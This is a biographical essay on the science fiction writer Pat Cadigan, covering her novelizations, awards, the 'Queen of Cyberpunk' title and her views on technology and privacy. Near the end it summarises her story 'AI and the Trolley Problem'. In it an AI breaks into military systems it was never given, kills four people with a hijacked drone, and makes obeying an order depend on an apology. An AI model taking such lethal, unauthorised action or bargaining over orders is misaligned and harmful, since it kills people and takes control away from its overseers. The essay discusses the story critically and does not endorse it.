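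She was just as pleased when Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, called her a hard science fiction writer, meaning one who builds stories on real science. Cadigan is dyslexic and has dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, and she thinks she might otherwise have become a physicist or mathematician. She says studying science while she was bad at it made her very good at learning.

### The novel that keeps growing

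Cadigan thinks of a short story as a clip from something longer that began earlier and will continue afterwards. Readers often ask her when the book is coming. She started one for "Girl-Thing", *See You When You Get There*, just after her mother died at the end of 2012. She told Locus that after two or three months she had 80,000 words, many of them worth keeping. She then had to stop for a year because she had promised so many short stories to other people.

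Illness also interrupted the novel. Doctors found uterine cancer in 2013 and operated successfully, but it came back in 2014 in an incurable form. Treatment has controlled it for far longer than the two years her oncologist thought likely. She writes about the cancer on a public blog, where she has told friends that they don't need to find the perfect thing to say.

The novel takes place 150 years after the story. One of its main characters, Zee, grew up far from Earth and once spent a virtual day there, riding along with a pen pal. She found it unbearably rushed. School stopped for lunch just as it got going, and another Tuesday was always on the way. Children on Earth who visit the outer planets have to do it in half-day instalments because everything there takes so long.

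In 2018 Cadigan told Thornton that the book got more complicated every time she looked at it. People in her habitats can't simply walk into a room, because they would be breathing someone else's air. They therefore live under constant surveillance and expect to, since anyone the system loses track of is in danger. She didn't much like some of the social arrangements that followed from this, but thought life in space would require them. By October 2025 the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction still did not list the novel among her published books.

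### Writing the book before the film exists

A novelization retells a film in prose, and publishers want it in shops on the day the film opens. Printing and distributing a book takes longer than the last stages of making a film, so the novelist normally works from the script during shooting. Cadigan gets no advance screenings, and she cannot change the book if the director cuts or adds a scene after it has gone to press. This is why novelizations often differ from the films.

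Cadigan was lucky, in a sense, that the studio sent her the new script for *Cellular* (2004), a thriller with Kim Basinger, when she was only a hundred pages into the novelization. The script was entirely different, so she started again.

*Jason X* (2005) presented her with the opposite problem. The film, which sends the masked killer of the *Friday the 13th* series into space, was already out on DVD, so nothing could change. But it didn't have enough story to fill the word count the studio required, so Cadigan made up histories for the characters and added a reason why Jason always kills people for having sex.

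After a long break from tie-ins, Cadigan wrote three for the publisher Titan, beginning in 2018 with *Harley Quinn: Mad Love*. Paul Dini, who co-created the character for a Batman cartoon, wrote a detailed outline, and Cadigan turned it into prose. They had never met and worked entirely through their editor. Some readers refuse any story that puts Harley with the Joker, because he abuses her. Cadigan defended the book by saying that people who are sure they would never end up in such a relationship don't realise how it can creep up on them.

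The other two accompany the film *Alita: Battle Angel*, which is based on a Japanese comic about a cyborg girl. *Iron City* is a prequel with its own story, and the second book is a novelization of the film. Cadigan expected the novelization to come out with the film in December 2018, but the studio moved the film to February 2019, and the book also came out that year.

### A duet with William Gibson

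Cadigan based her novel *Alien 3* (2021) on an unfilmed script, so nobody could change the script while she worked. William Gibson, who wrote *Neuromancer* and had been her friend for almost forty years, wrote the script as a sequel to *Aliens*, but the studio made a different film in 1992. In Gibson's version, the soldier Hicks and the girl Newt survive. Their ship passes through the territory of a rival power, the Union of Progressive Peoples, and reaches a huge military space station where scientists experiment on the aliens.

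Cadigan adapted William Gibson's unused *Alien 3* script into a novel. "That's a big check mark on my bucket list," she told SYFY WIRE in *William Gibson's unused 'Alien 3' script scores a chilling new novel adaptation*, calling the book a duet with Gibson. She told Jonathan Wright of *SFX* magazine that if the studio had filmed Gibson's script, *Alien 3* wouldn't have left such a bad taste in everybody's mouth.

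Gibson wrote two drafts of the script. A comic and an audio drama had already used the second, so Cadigan worked from the first, which fans had been reading online for years. According to the fan-written encyclopedia entry *Alien 3* on Fandom, she changed little but added a good deal. She opens with a long account of the first two films and of how people came to settle in space. She also gives names and more dialogue to supporting characters whom Gibson had left anonymous. A script can leave such characters nameless because actors will give them faces, but a novelist has to make them distinct in other ways. One of her few changes is that Ripley has been adrift for forty-seven years instead of fifty-seven.

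### *Ultraman* and *Ultraseven*

Cadigan got a job writing books based on *Ultraman*, a Japanese series about a giant from space who fights monsters, nearly sixty years after she watched it as a child. At thirteen she used to run home from school to see it, though the channel was so fuzzy that she often couldn't read the subtitles. She told the podcast network Plutopia that the people behind the books asked whether she would like to write them because she was one of the very few Americans who had seen the original series.

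For *Ultraman* (2023), Cadigan had to make one novel out of a series with more than thirty separate episodes. She had written fix-ups before, so the problem was familiar. The studio chose which episodes to use, and Cadigan decided not to hide the breaks between them, as she explained in Ultraman Connection's *An Interview with Writer Pat Cadigan*. She connected them through one storyline, in which Ultraman accidentally kills a man named Hayata when he comes to Earth. Ultraman then merges with him to bring him back to life and takes on his duties, a promise that each new monster tests.

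Titan published *Ultraseven*, her most recent book, in July 2025. She picked the episodes for it herself. She thinks the strength of both series is that the hero has people who back him up.

### Why she does it, and three Scribe Awards

People have asked Cadigan why she spends time on tie-ins when her own work matters so much. She answers that once people have finished with galleries and required reading, they take their cues from popular culture and set their moral compasses by it. If so, she says, "they might as well read a really good writer like me!" She points out that James Blish, a respected novelist, turned *Star Trek* episodes into prose decades ago. She also says the work is fun and reminds her how to keep a story moving.

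This is a good argument for writing tie-ins well, but it doesn't quite answer the worry about what she might have written instead. Since 2018 she has published six tie-in books and no novel of her own. But giving up the tie-ins might not have got *See You When You Get There* finished, because they come with a deadline and an outline or script, and it has neither. She won't write scripts herself, because she would have to pitch them. She told Plutopia in 2023 that her idea of a pitch is studio executives coming to explain why she should give them the time of day.

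Other tie-in writers evidently rate these books highly. Cadigan has won the International Association of Media Tie-in Writers' Scribe Award for an adapted novel three times. *Alita: Battle Angel* won in 2020, according to Locus' *2020 Scribe Awards Winners* (2020). It beat three other nominees, including a Batman novel co-written by Christa Faust, whom Cadigan had cited to Thornton as proof that very good writers write tie-ins. *Alien 3* beat two others in 2022, according to Locus' *2022 Scribe Award Winners* (2022), and *Ultraman* beat three in 2024, according to the association's *2024 Scribe Award Winners* (2024). These are small fields, but the three books adapt different kinds of source material, so the wins can't be put down to one popular franchise. *Ultraseven* was not among the five nominees in Sci-Fi Bulletin's *2026 Scribe winners announced* (2026).

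### Guest of honour and teacher

Since moving to London, Cadigan has regularly travelled to conventions. She went to the 2007 Worldcon in Japan, where the Hugo trophy included a figure of Ultraman, and says she still envies everyone who won one. In 2010 she was a guest at Finncon, a Finnish convention, and in 2011 she gave a keynote at Virtual Futures, a University of Warwick conference she had first attended in 1994.

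In 2016 Worldcon returned to Kansas City as MidAmeriCon II. Cadigan, who had looked after Heinlein there forty years earlier, was now a guest of honour herself. She also hosted the Hugo ceremony, with help from the fantasy writer Jan Siegel.

She also returned to the University of Kansas to teach, and spent three weeks as guest instructor at Christopher McKitterick's short fiction workshops. A student at Clarion West told her about lending *Synners* to a boss who seemed likely to enjoy it. The boss returned it and called its author "a woman without any femininity at all", Cadigan told Ryan.

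By the 2018 Worldcon in San Jose, Cadigan was asking for only a signing and a small informal chat with readers. She then agreed to join George R. R. Martin and John Kessel in a tribute to her old editor Gardner Dozois, who had died that May. "I've done every panel in the world twice," she told Eby, and she thought someone else should have a chance.

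## Where does "Queen of Cyberpunk" come from, and what does Cadigan say about technology?

Eby's interview appeared on the website of Rhizome, a digital art organisation, under the title *The Queen of Cyberpunk*. Journalists, editors and conference organisers have called Cadigan this since the 1990s. They often credit the Guardian, though few have probably seen the article.

### A title from the *Guardian*

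Marianne Brace wrote the article in March 1994, according to a footnote in Brown's 2011 retrospective for Strange Horizons. Brown could not find the article online and cited Cadigan as the source. Eby also names Brace but does not date or quote the article, so the attribution still relies on Cadigan's word.

Cadigan's account is believable on this point. She was in London that same month to speak at the Institute of Contemporary Arts (ICA), which would have given a British newspaper a reason to write about her. *Biography*, a page that CyberArtsWeb copied from her own homepage in about 1998, already says that the Guardian had acclaimed her as "The Queen of Cyberpunk". The article was only four years old then, and anyone who doubted the claim could have checked it in a library. But nobody has shown what Brace wrote, so the phrase may have been a considered judgement or only a headline.

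The title then spread through biographical notes, which writers usually supply themselves. The Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona uses it in her speaker's profile, and an author's note in Strange Horizons opens with it. Cadigan evidently liked the title but didn't take it very seriously. When the online magazine The Infinite Matrix ran an excerpt from *Dervish Is Digital*, the note beside it ranked the Queen of Cyberpunk below another queen, apparently her cat, Miss Kitty.

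In 1996 Gillian Anderson, who played Scully in *The X-Files*, gave Cadigan a grander title when introducing her in the BBC series *Future Fantastic*. "Scully called me the queen of science fiction!" Cadigan told Salon proudly over dinner in 1998, and then snorted. *How Cyberpunk lit influenced technology* (O'Reilly, 2001), an interview for the technology news site The Register, gives the same wording. Brown gives "the queen of modern science fiction" but cites Salon's profile, which does not contain the word "modern", so the shorter version is probably right. Neither version mentions cyberpunk, but Salon still used the older title in its headline.

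By 2001 Bruce Sterling was calling Cadigan the "Old-Skool Queen o' Cyberpunk", and Thornton later called her the "undisputed" queen. Bruce Bethke, whose story "Cyberpunk" gave the genre its name, was less respectful. He wrote in Stupefying Stories (2021) that she seemed to want recognition as something like the genre's "Den Mother", and he thought any elder spokesperson for punk was a contradiction in terms.

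### Does she deserve it?

Cadigan was the only woman in *Mirrorshades*, and critics call both of her Clarke Award-winning novels cyberpunk. She also edited *The Ultimate Cyberpunk* (2002), an anthology that tries to cover the genre from its forerunners to its descendants. According to Brown, it starts with writers such as Alfred Bester, Philip K. Dick and James Tiptree Jr., the pen name of Alice Sheldon. It continues through the 1980s, with part of an unfinished comic-book version of Gibson's *Neuromancer*, and reaches a story by Paul McAuley that is more about biology than computers. Unlike Sterling, Cadigan wasn't announcing a movement. She titled her introduction "Not a Manifesto" and praised cyberpunk for never shying away from "The Next Question".

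An anthologist gets to decide where a genre began and who belongs in it, so the book is a good argument for calling Cadigan the "Queen of Cyberpunk". The best argument against it comes from Cadigan herself. According to the host's introduction to a 2001 Powell's interview, she never felt she was "at the heart of it". But a Strange Horizons review of *Dervish Is Digital* placed her in "the small core of writers at the heart of cyberpunk". They can both be right, because the reviewer was thinking of whose work defined the movement, while Cadigan was remembering who knew whom.

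She has also said repeatedly that she never set out to write cyberpunk. "I was just writing," she told Locus in 2016, and she told Cyberpunks that her connection with the genre was "pure chance". But in about 2018 she told Roy Christopher, in *Pat Cadigan: Eyes on the Skies*, that she neither disowned cyberpunk nor distanced herself from it. She thinks people recognised it as a genre only after it had been around for a while.

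Cadigan describes what the cyberpunk writers had in common more in terms of their lives than their ideas. She told O'Reilly that cyberpunk was a reaction against "old boy sci-fi", which was about white men in space inventing things, and that most of its writers had been poor. She said that people who have to beg on the street are part of the black economy, and that many of the cyberpunks were close to that themselves. In 2025 she told Plutopia that she hadn't known much about what was going on, but recalled another writer, probably John Shirley, describing cyberpunk as a tribal thing among baby boomers, the first generation to grow up with mass media.

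The title also leaves out a lot of her work. Cadigan told Thornton that she had written more short horror and fantasy than short science fiction. "The Power and the Passion" is about a vampire hunter, and *Patterns* was nominated for the Bram Stoker Award, an American horror prize. In 1998 she had a finished horror novel, which she told Persson she would rewrite and sell if it turned out to be worth her time. "Queen of Cyberpunk" fairly describes the author of her five novels, which are all about people and machines that get into their minds, but it is a poor guide to her short stories.

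### The question only one panellist gets

In July 2001, Cadigan sat on a panel of British writers at Soleil Noir, a noir fiction festival in the south of France. The moderator, Maxim Jakubowski, asked the others about their work but asked Cadigan how she felt about being the only woman.

She described this to Powell a few weeks later. She didn't blame Jakubowski, who needed questions that would stay lively despite the pauses for translation, and they had agreed that the question was legitimate. But after almost twenty years, she said, people still put that kind of question to her and to no other writer. As far as she knew, nobody had ever asked Sterling why there weren't more women in cyberpunk. She had no explanation to offer either. She joked that if there was a conspiracy, it was so efficient that it had to be extraterrestrial, but she said that nobody was stopping women and that the statistics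 might not mean much.

Sterling joined the discussion about twelve hours later. He listed women who were writing cyberpunk, including Melissa Scott, Lisa Mason and Tricia Sullivan, and said there were now more of them than there had been men in *Mirrorshades*. He called the shortage of women imaginary and thought people believed in it because Cadigan "overshadows the others so thoroughly". He also suggested that a more provocative question would be why the others weren't any good, which weakens his praise of Cadigan. But he had noticed that calling Cadigan the queen makes it easier to forget that other women write the same kind of book, since there is normally only one queen at a time.

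Cadigan's view of the scarcity of women has changed a little. In 2018 she still called it a statistical anomaly, though she thought it was easing. More recently she pointed to a cause, telling Ryan that when Kim Stanley Robinson started out, his editors made him use his middle name in case readers took "Kim" for a woman and didn't buy the books. She said things had really begun to shift after the 1990s, and remembered moderating a panel of five that included four women who wrote hard science fiction. She also warned that the gains could be lost.

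### London, Warwick and MIT

Cadigan told Persson in 1998 that people no longer pigeonholed her as a cyberpunk writer. They thought of her more as "someone who knows about that stuff". She had earned that reputation largely by giving talks.

Cadigan began receiving invitations to speak about technology before the Guardian article. According to *Biography*, she was on a panel of writers at the Whitney Museum in New York in March 1992, discussing the future of the body and technology. In October 1993 the magazine *Mademoiselle* named her one of six "computer goddesses". In 1994 she spoke at three conferences. She discussed gender and technology at the ICA's "Seduced and Abandoned: The Body in the Virtual World" in March. In May she appeared with the Australian performance artist Stelarc at Virtual Futures, at the University of Warwick. She also spoke at Women in Cyberspace, at MIT, where the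 other speakers included Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers.

Warwick made a strong impression on her. She was still living in the Kansas suburbs, where nobody she knew talked about technology and culture that way, and she told Eby she'd had no idea so much was going on. She particularly admired VNS Matrix, a group of feminist artists. Men had painted women as they wished to see them for centuries, and these women were taking the technology out of men's hands to make pictures of themselves. After she moved to London, she became a visiting scholar at Warwick's Cybernetic Culture Research Unit.

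Cadigan told Christopher, "I've always been an end-user," and said she was the sort who gets the faulty monitor, just as she always got the supermarket trolley with the wobbly wheel. In 2001 she was taking a course in building computers because she was sick of shops selling her bad ones. She said she liked hardware but that software baffled her. Even so, she objects when people assume she knows nothing. When her iPad failed after an update, she reset it several times and then took it to an Apple shop, where a man taught her to reset it as if she had never seen an iPad before. She told Christopher that society had always tried to tell her who she was, and that it was worse than ever now that she was older.

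### What she says about the future

Cadigan's interest in machines may have begun at age five, when surgeons corrected a heart defect and she woke with a tube in her chest that connected her to a large, noisy machine. She told Cyberpunks, half seriously, that she had been a cyborg then. Growing up with television, she saw that people made technology and that technology then changed society.

She thinks inventors are bad at predicting those changes. Her favourite example is the waterbed, which Heinlein described in *Stranger in a Strange Land* as a hospital bed. She told O'Reilly that she had yet to hear of a hospital that used one. She tends to write about what she calls "reluctant insiders", people whom a technology affects whether they like it or not. Her general predictions are about money. She told Linda Castellani, who hosted Powell's interview, that whatever people become able to do,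 they will most likely "take the path that costs less".

Cadigan is wary of taking credit for predicting the future. Science fiction "has always been about the 'now'", she told Salon in 1998. When O'Reilly asked whether she had predicted, in *Mindplayers*, the management theory that workers need a portfolio of identities, she replied that the stories had started as a way of making fun of Hallmark. In her last year there, the company moved its verses from index cards to a computer and gave every sentiment a four-digit serial number. An order might be for six lines on "how much you mean" (HMYM) with a "wish for day" (WFD), suitable for a mother and with no rhymes in "oo". She was the only one who found this grotesque. The computer came too late to have inspired the first *Mindplayers* stories, which date from the start of the decade, but Hallmark must have been sorting feelings by type for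 years before it arrived.

If science fiction is about the present, it makes sense that cyberpunk came to look ordinary. Cadigan told Persson in 1998 that the mainstream had absorbed it very quickly. For *It Evolved Into Birds* (2012), Vice asked ten people what had happened to the genre, and she answered that nothing had: "it's just more evenly distributed now." She was playing on a remark usually credited to Gibson, that the future is already here but not very evenly distributed. By 2016 she was warning new readers of *Synners* that it contained less science fiction than it used to. She told Locus that people always ask where their flying car is, but her generation of writers had promised a different future: "We promised you a dark technological dystopia. How do you like it?"

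Privacy is the part of that dystopia she talks about most. When she returned to Virtual Futures in July 2011, she spoke about the fear of missing out that social networks encourage and about how the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed the world. "We've given up privacy for the sake of convenience," she said. She repeated the point to Locus in 2016, giving the example of loyalty cards, which offer discounts while recording what the customer buys. She laughed at people who complain about privacy but have a Facebook account, and said that those who post holiday photographs while they are away might as well call their page "pleaseburgleme.com". Cadigan has a Facebook page herself, and announced her cancer on it, but her rule is to put nothing online that she wouldn't write on a sheet and hang on the front of her house.

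The rule works for holiday photographs but doesn't help much with loyalty cards, because the customer never sees the record and can't decide what goes into it. Eby raised a similar problem in September 2018 by asking about "data extractivism", the idea that companies such as Google and Facebook make their money from the data people produce when they search and click "like". Cadigan had never heard the term and thought it sounded too fancy "for something we've always done". Record shops used to put up signs recommending one band to fans of another, and companies have always studied what people buy, though she said "there's just more data these days".

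She is right that market research is old, but the record shop is a weak comparison because a sign on a shelf collects no information about the person reading it, while a search engine can keep every question that person has asked it. Her own example of loyalty cards would have been a better precedent and would have made the practice sound less harmless.

### Felipe and the trolley problem

Cadigan's story *AI and the Trolley Problem* (2018), published on Tor.com, takes its title from a thought experiment in ethics. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one.

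The story takes place at Lakenwell, an old airbase in the English East Midlands where Americans are trying to build a truly intelligent machine. Their AI, Felipe Dos, runs most of the base, including four armed robots that the staff call donkeys. One morning Helen Matthias, the project's specialist in machine ethics, learns that Felipe has taken over a drone at an American training base, flown it fifty miles and blown up a ground control station in Utah. The attack killed four people and critically injured two. Felipe did not try to hide what he did, but he will now talk only to Helen, and only through a donkey while they walk around the perimeter.

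He explains that a pilot in the station was flying another drone to support a raid on a terrorist hideout. He estimated a ninety per cent chance that at least a dozen noncombatants would be killed or seriously hurt. He couldn't take control of that drone, and if he had disabled it, the military would have found another. So he kept the train from leaving the station.

Helen objects that the surviving terrorists will kill many more people. Felipe replies, "That isn't certain." This is the weak point in his reasoning, since his own estimate wasn't certain either. He acts on a probability when it favours the attack and dismisses one when it counts against it. Helen never quite makes this objection, although at one point she is tempted to use his phrase against him.

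Helen orders Felipe not to kill anyone on her side. He answers that the base commander must confirm the order, but he wants a formal apology first. That morning a colleague who had stopped taking her medication rode one of the donkeys like a horse, and Felipe says this damaged his credibility. Without claiming to feel insulted, he says a human in his position would be, so Helen may assume he is. Helen reports to the commander that they do not have a killer AI "at the moment", and that if they ever do, they will have only themselves to blame. She then tells the commander to write the apology.

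The story ends there, leaving open whether Felipe has any feelings or only knows which ones are appropriate, and whether that matters if he acts correctly. Helen doesn't find out how he got into military systems that nobody had programmed him to enter. He may or may not obey the order once the commander confirms it, and the army may shut the project down. The hardest question is whether he was wrong. Helen is sure he was, but the only reason she can find for exempting the people on her side is that they are fighting people who want to kill them.

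Readers on the site argued about the ending. Some felt the story broke off just as it was getting interesting, and one pointed out that the base plainly does have a killer AI. Another thought that settling the matter would have undermined the point that problems like this will keep coming. Cadigan told Thornton that she had raised a lot of questions without answering them, and "that's my idea of a story". She said she didn't have all the answers, and that those she had wouldn't fit everyone.

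That makes the story poor evidence of what she thinks about AI, and she has corrected this kind of reading before. When Powell asked whether the unregulated artificial reality in her novels meant she believed virtual worlds should be freer than real life, Cadigan said she had arranged it that way "strictly for my own convenience". She wanted to write about how people changed in artificial reality, not about its regulation.

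She has also discussed AI on the Plutopia podcast, but the published episode notes reveal little about her opinions. The December 2023 notes list artificial intelligence as a topic but quote her only on screenwriting. The notes for the first of two 2025 episodes mention AI and hacking. Those for the second mention "the challenges of AI and copyright" and the growing danger of deepfakes, but that is the network's wording, and the only passage quoted from Cadigan is about *Ultraman*.
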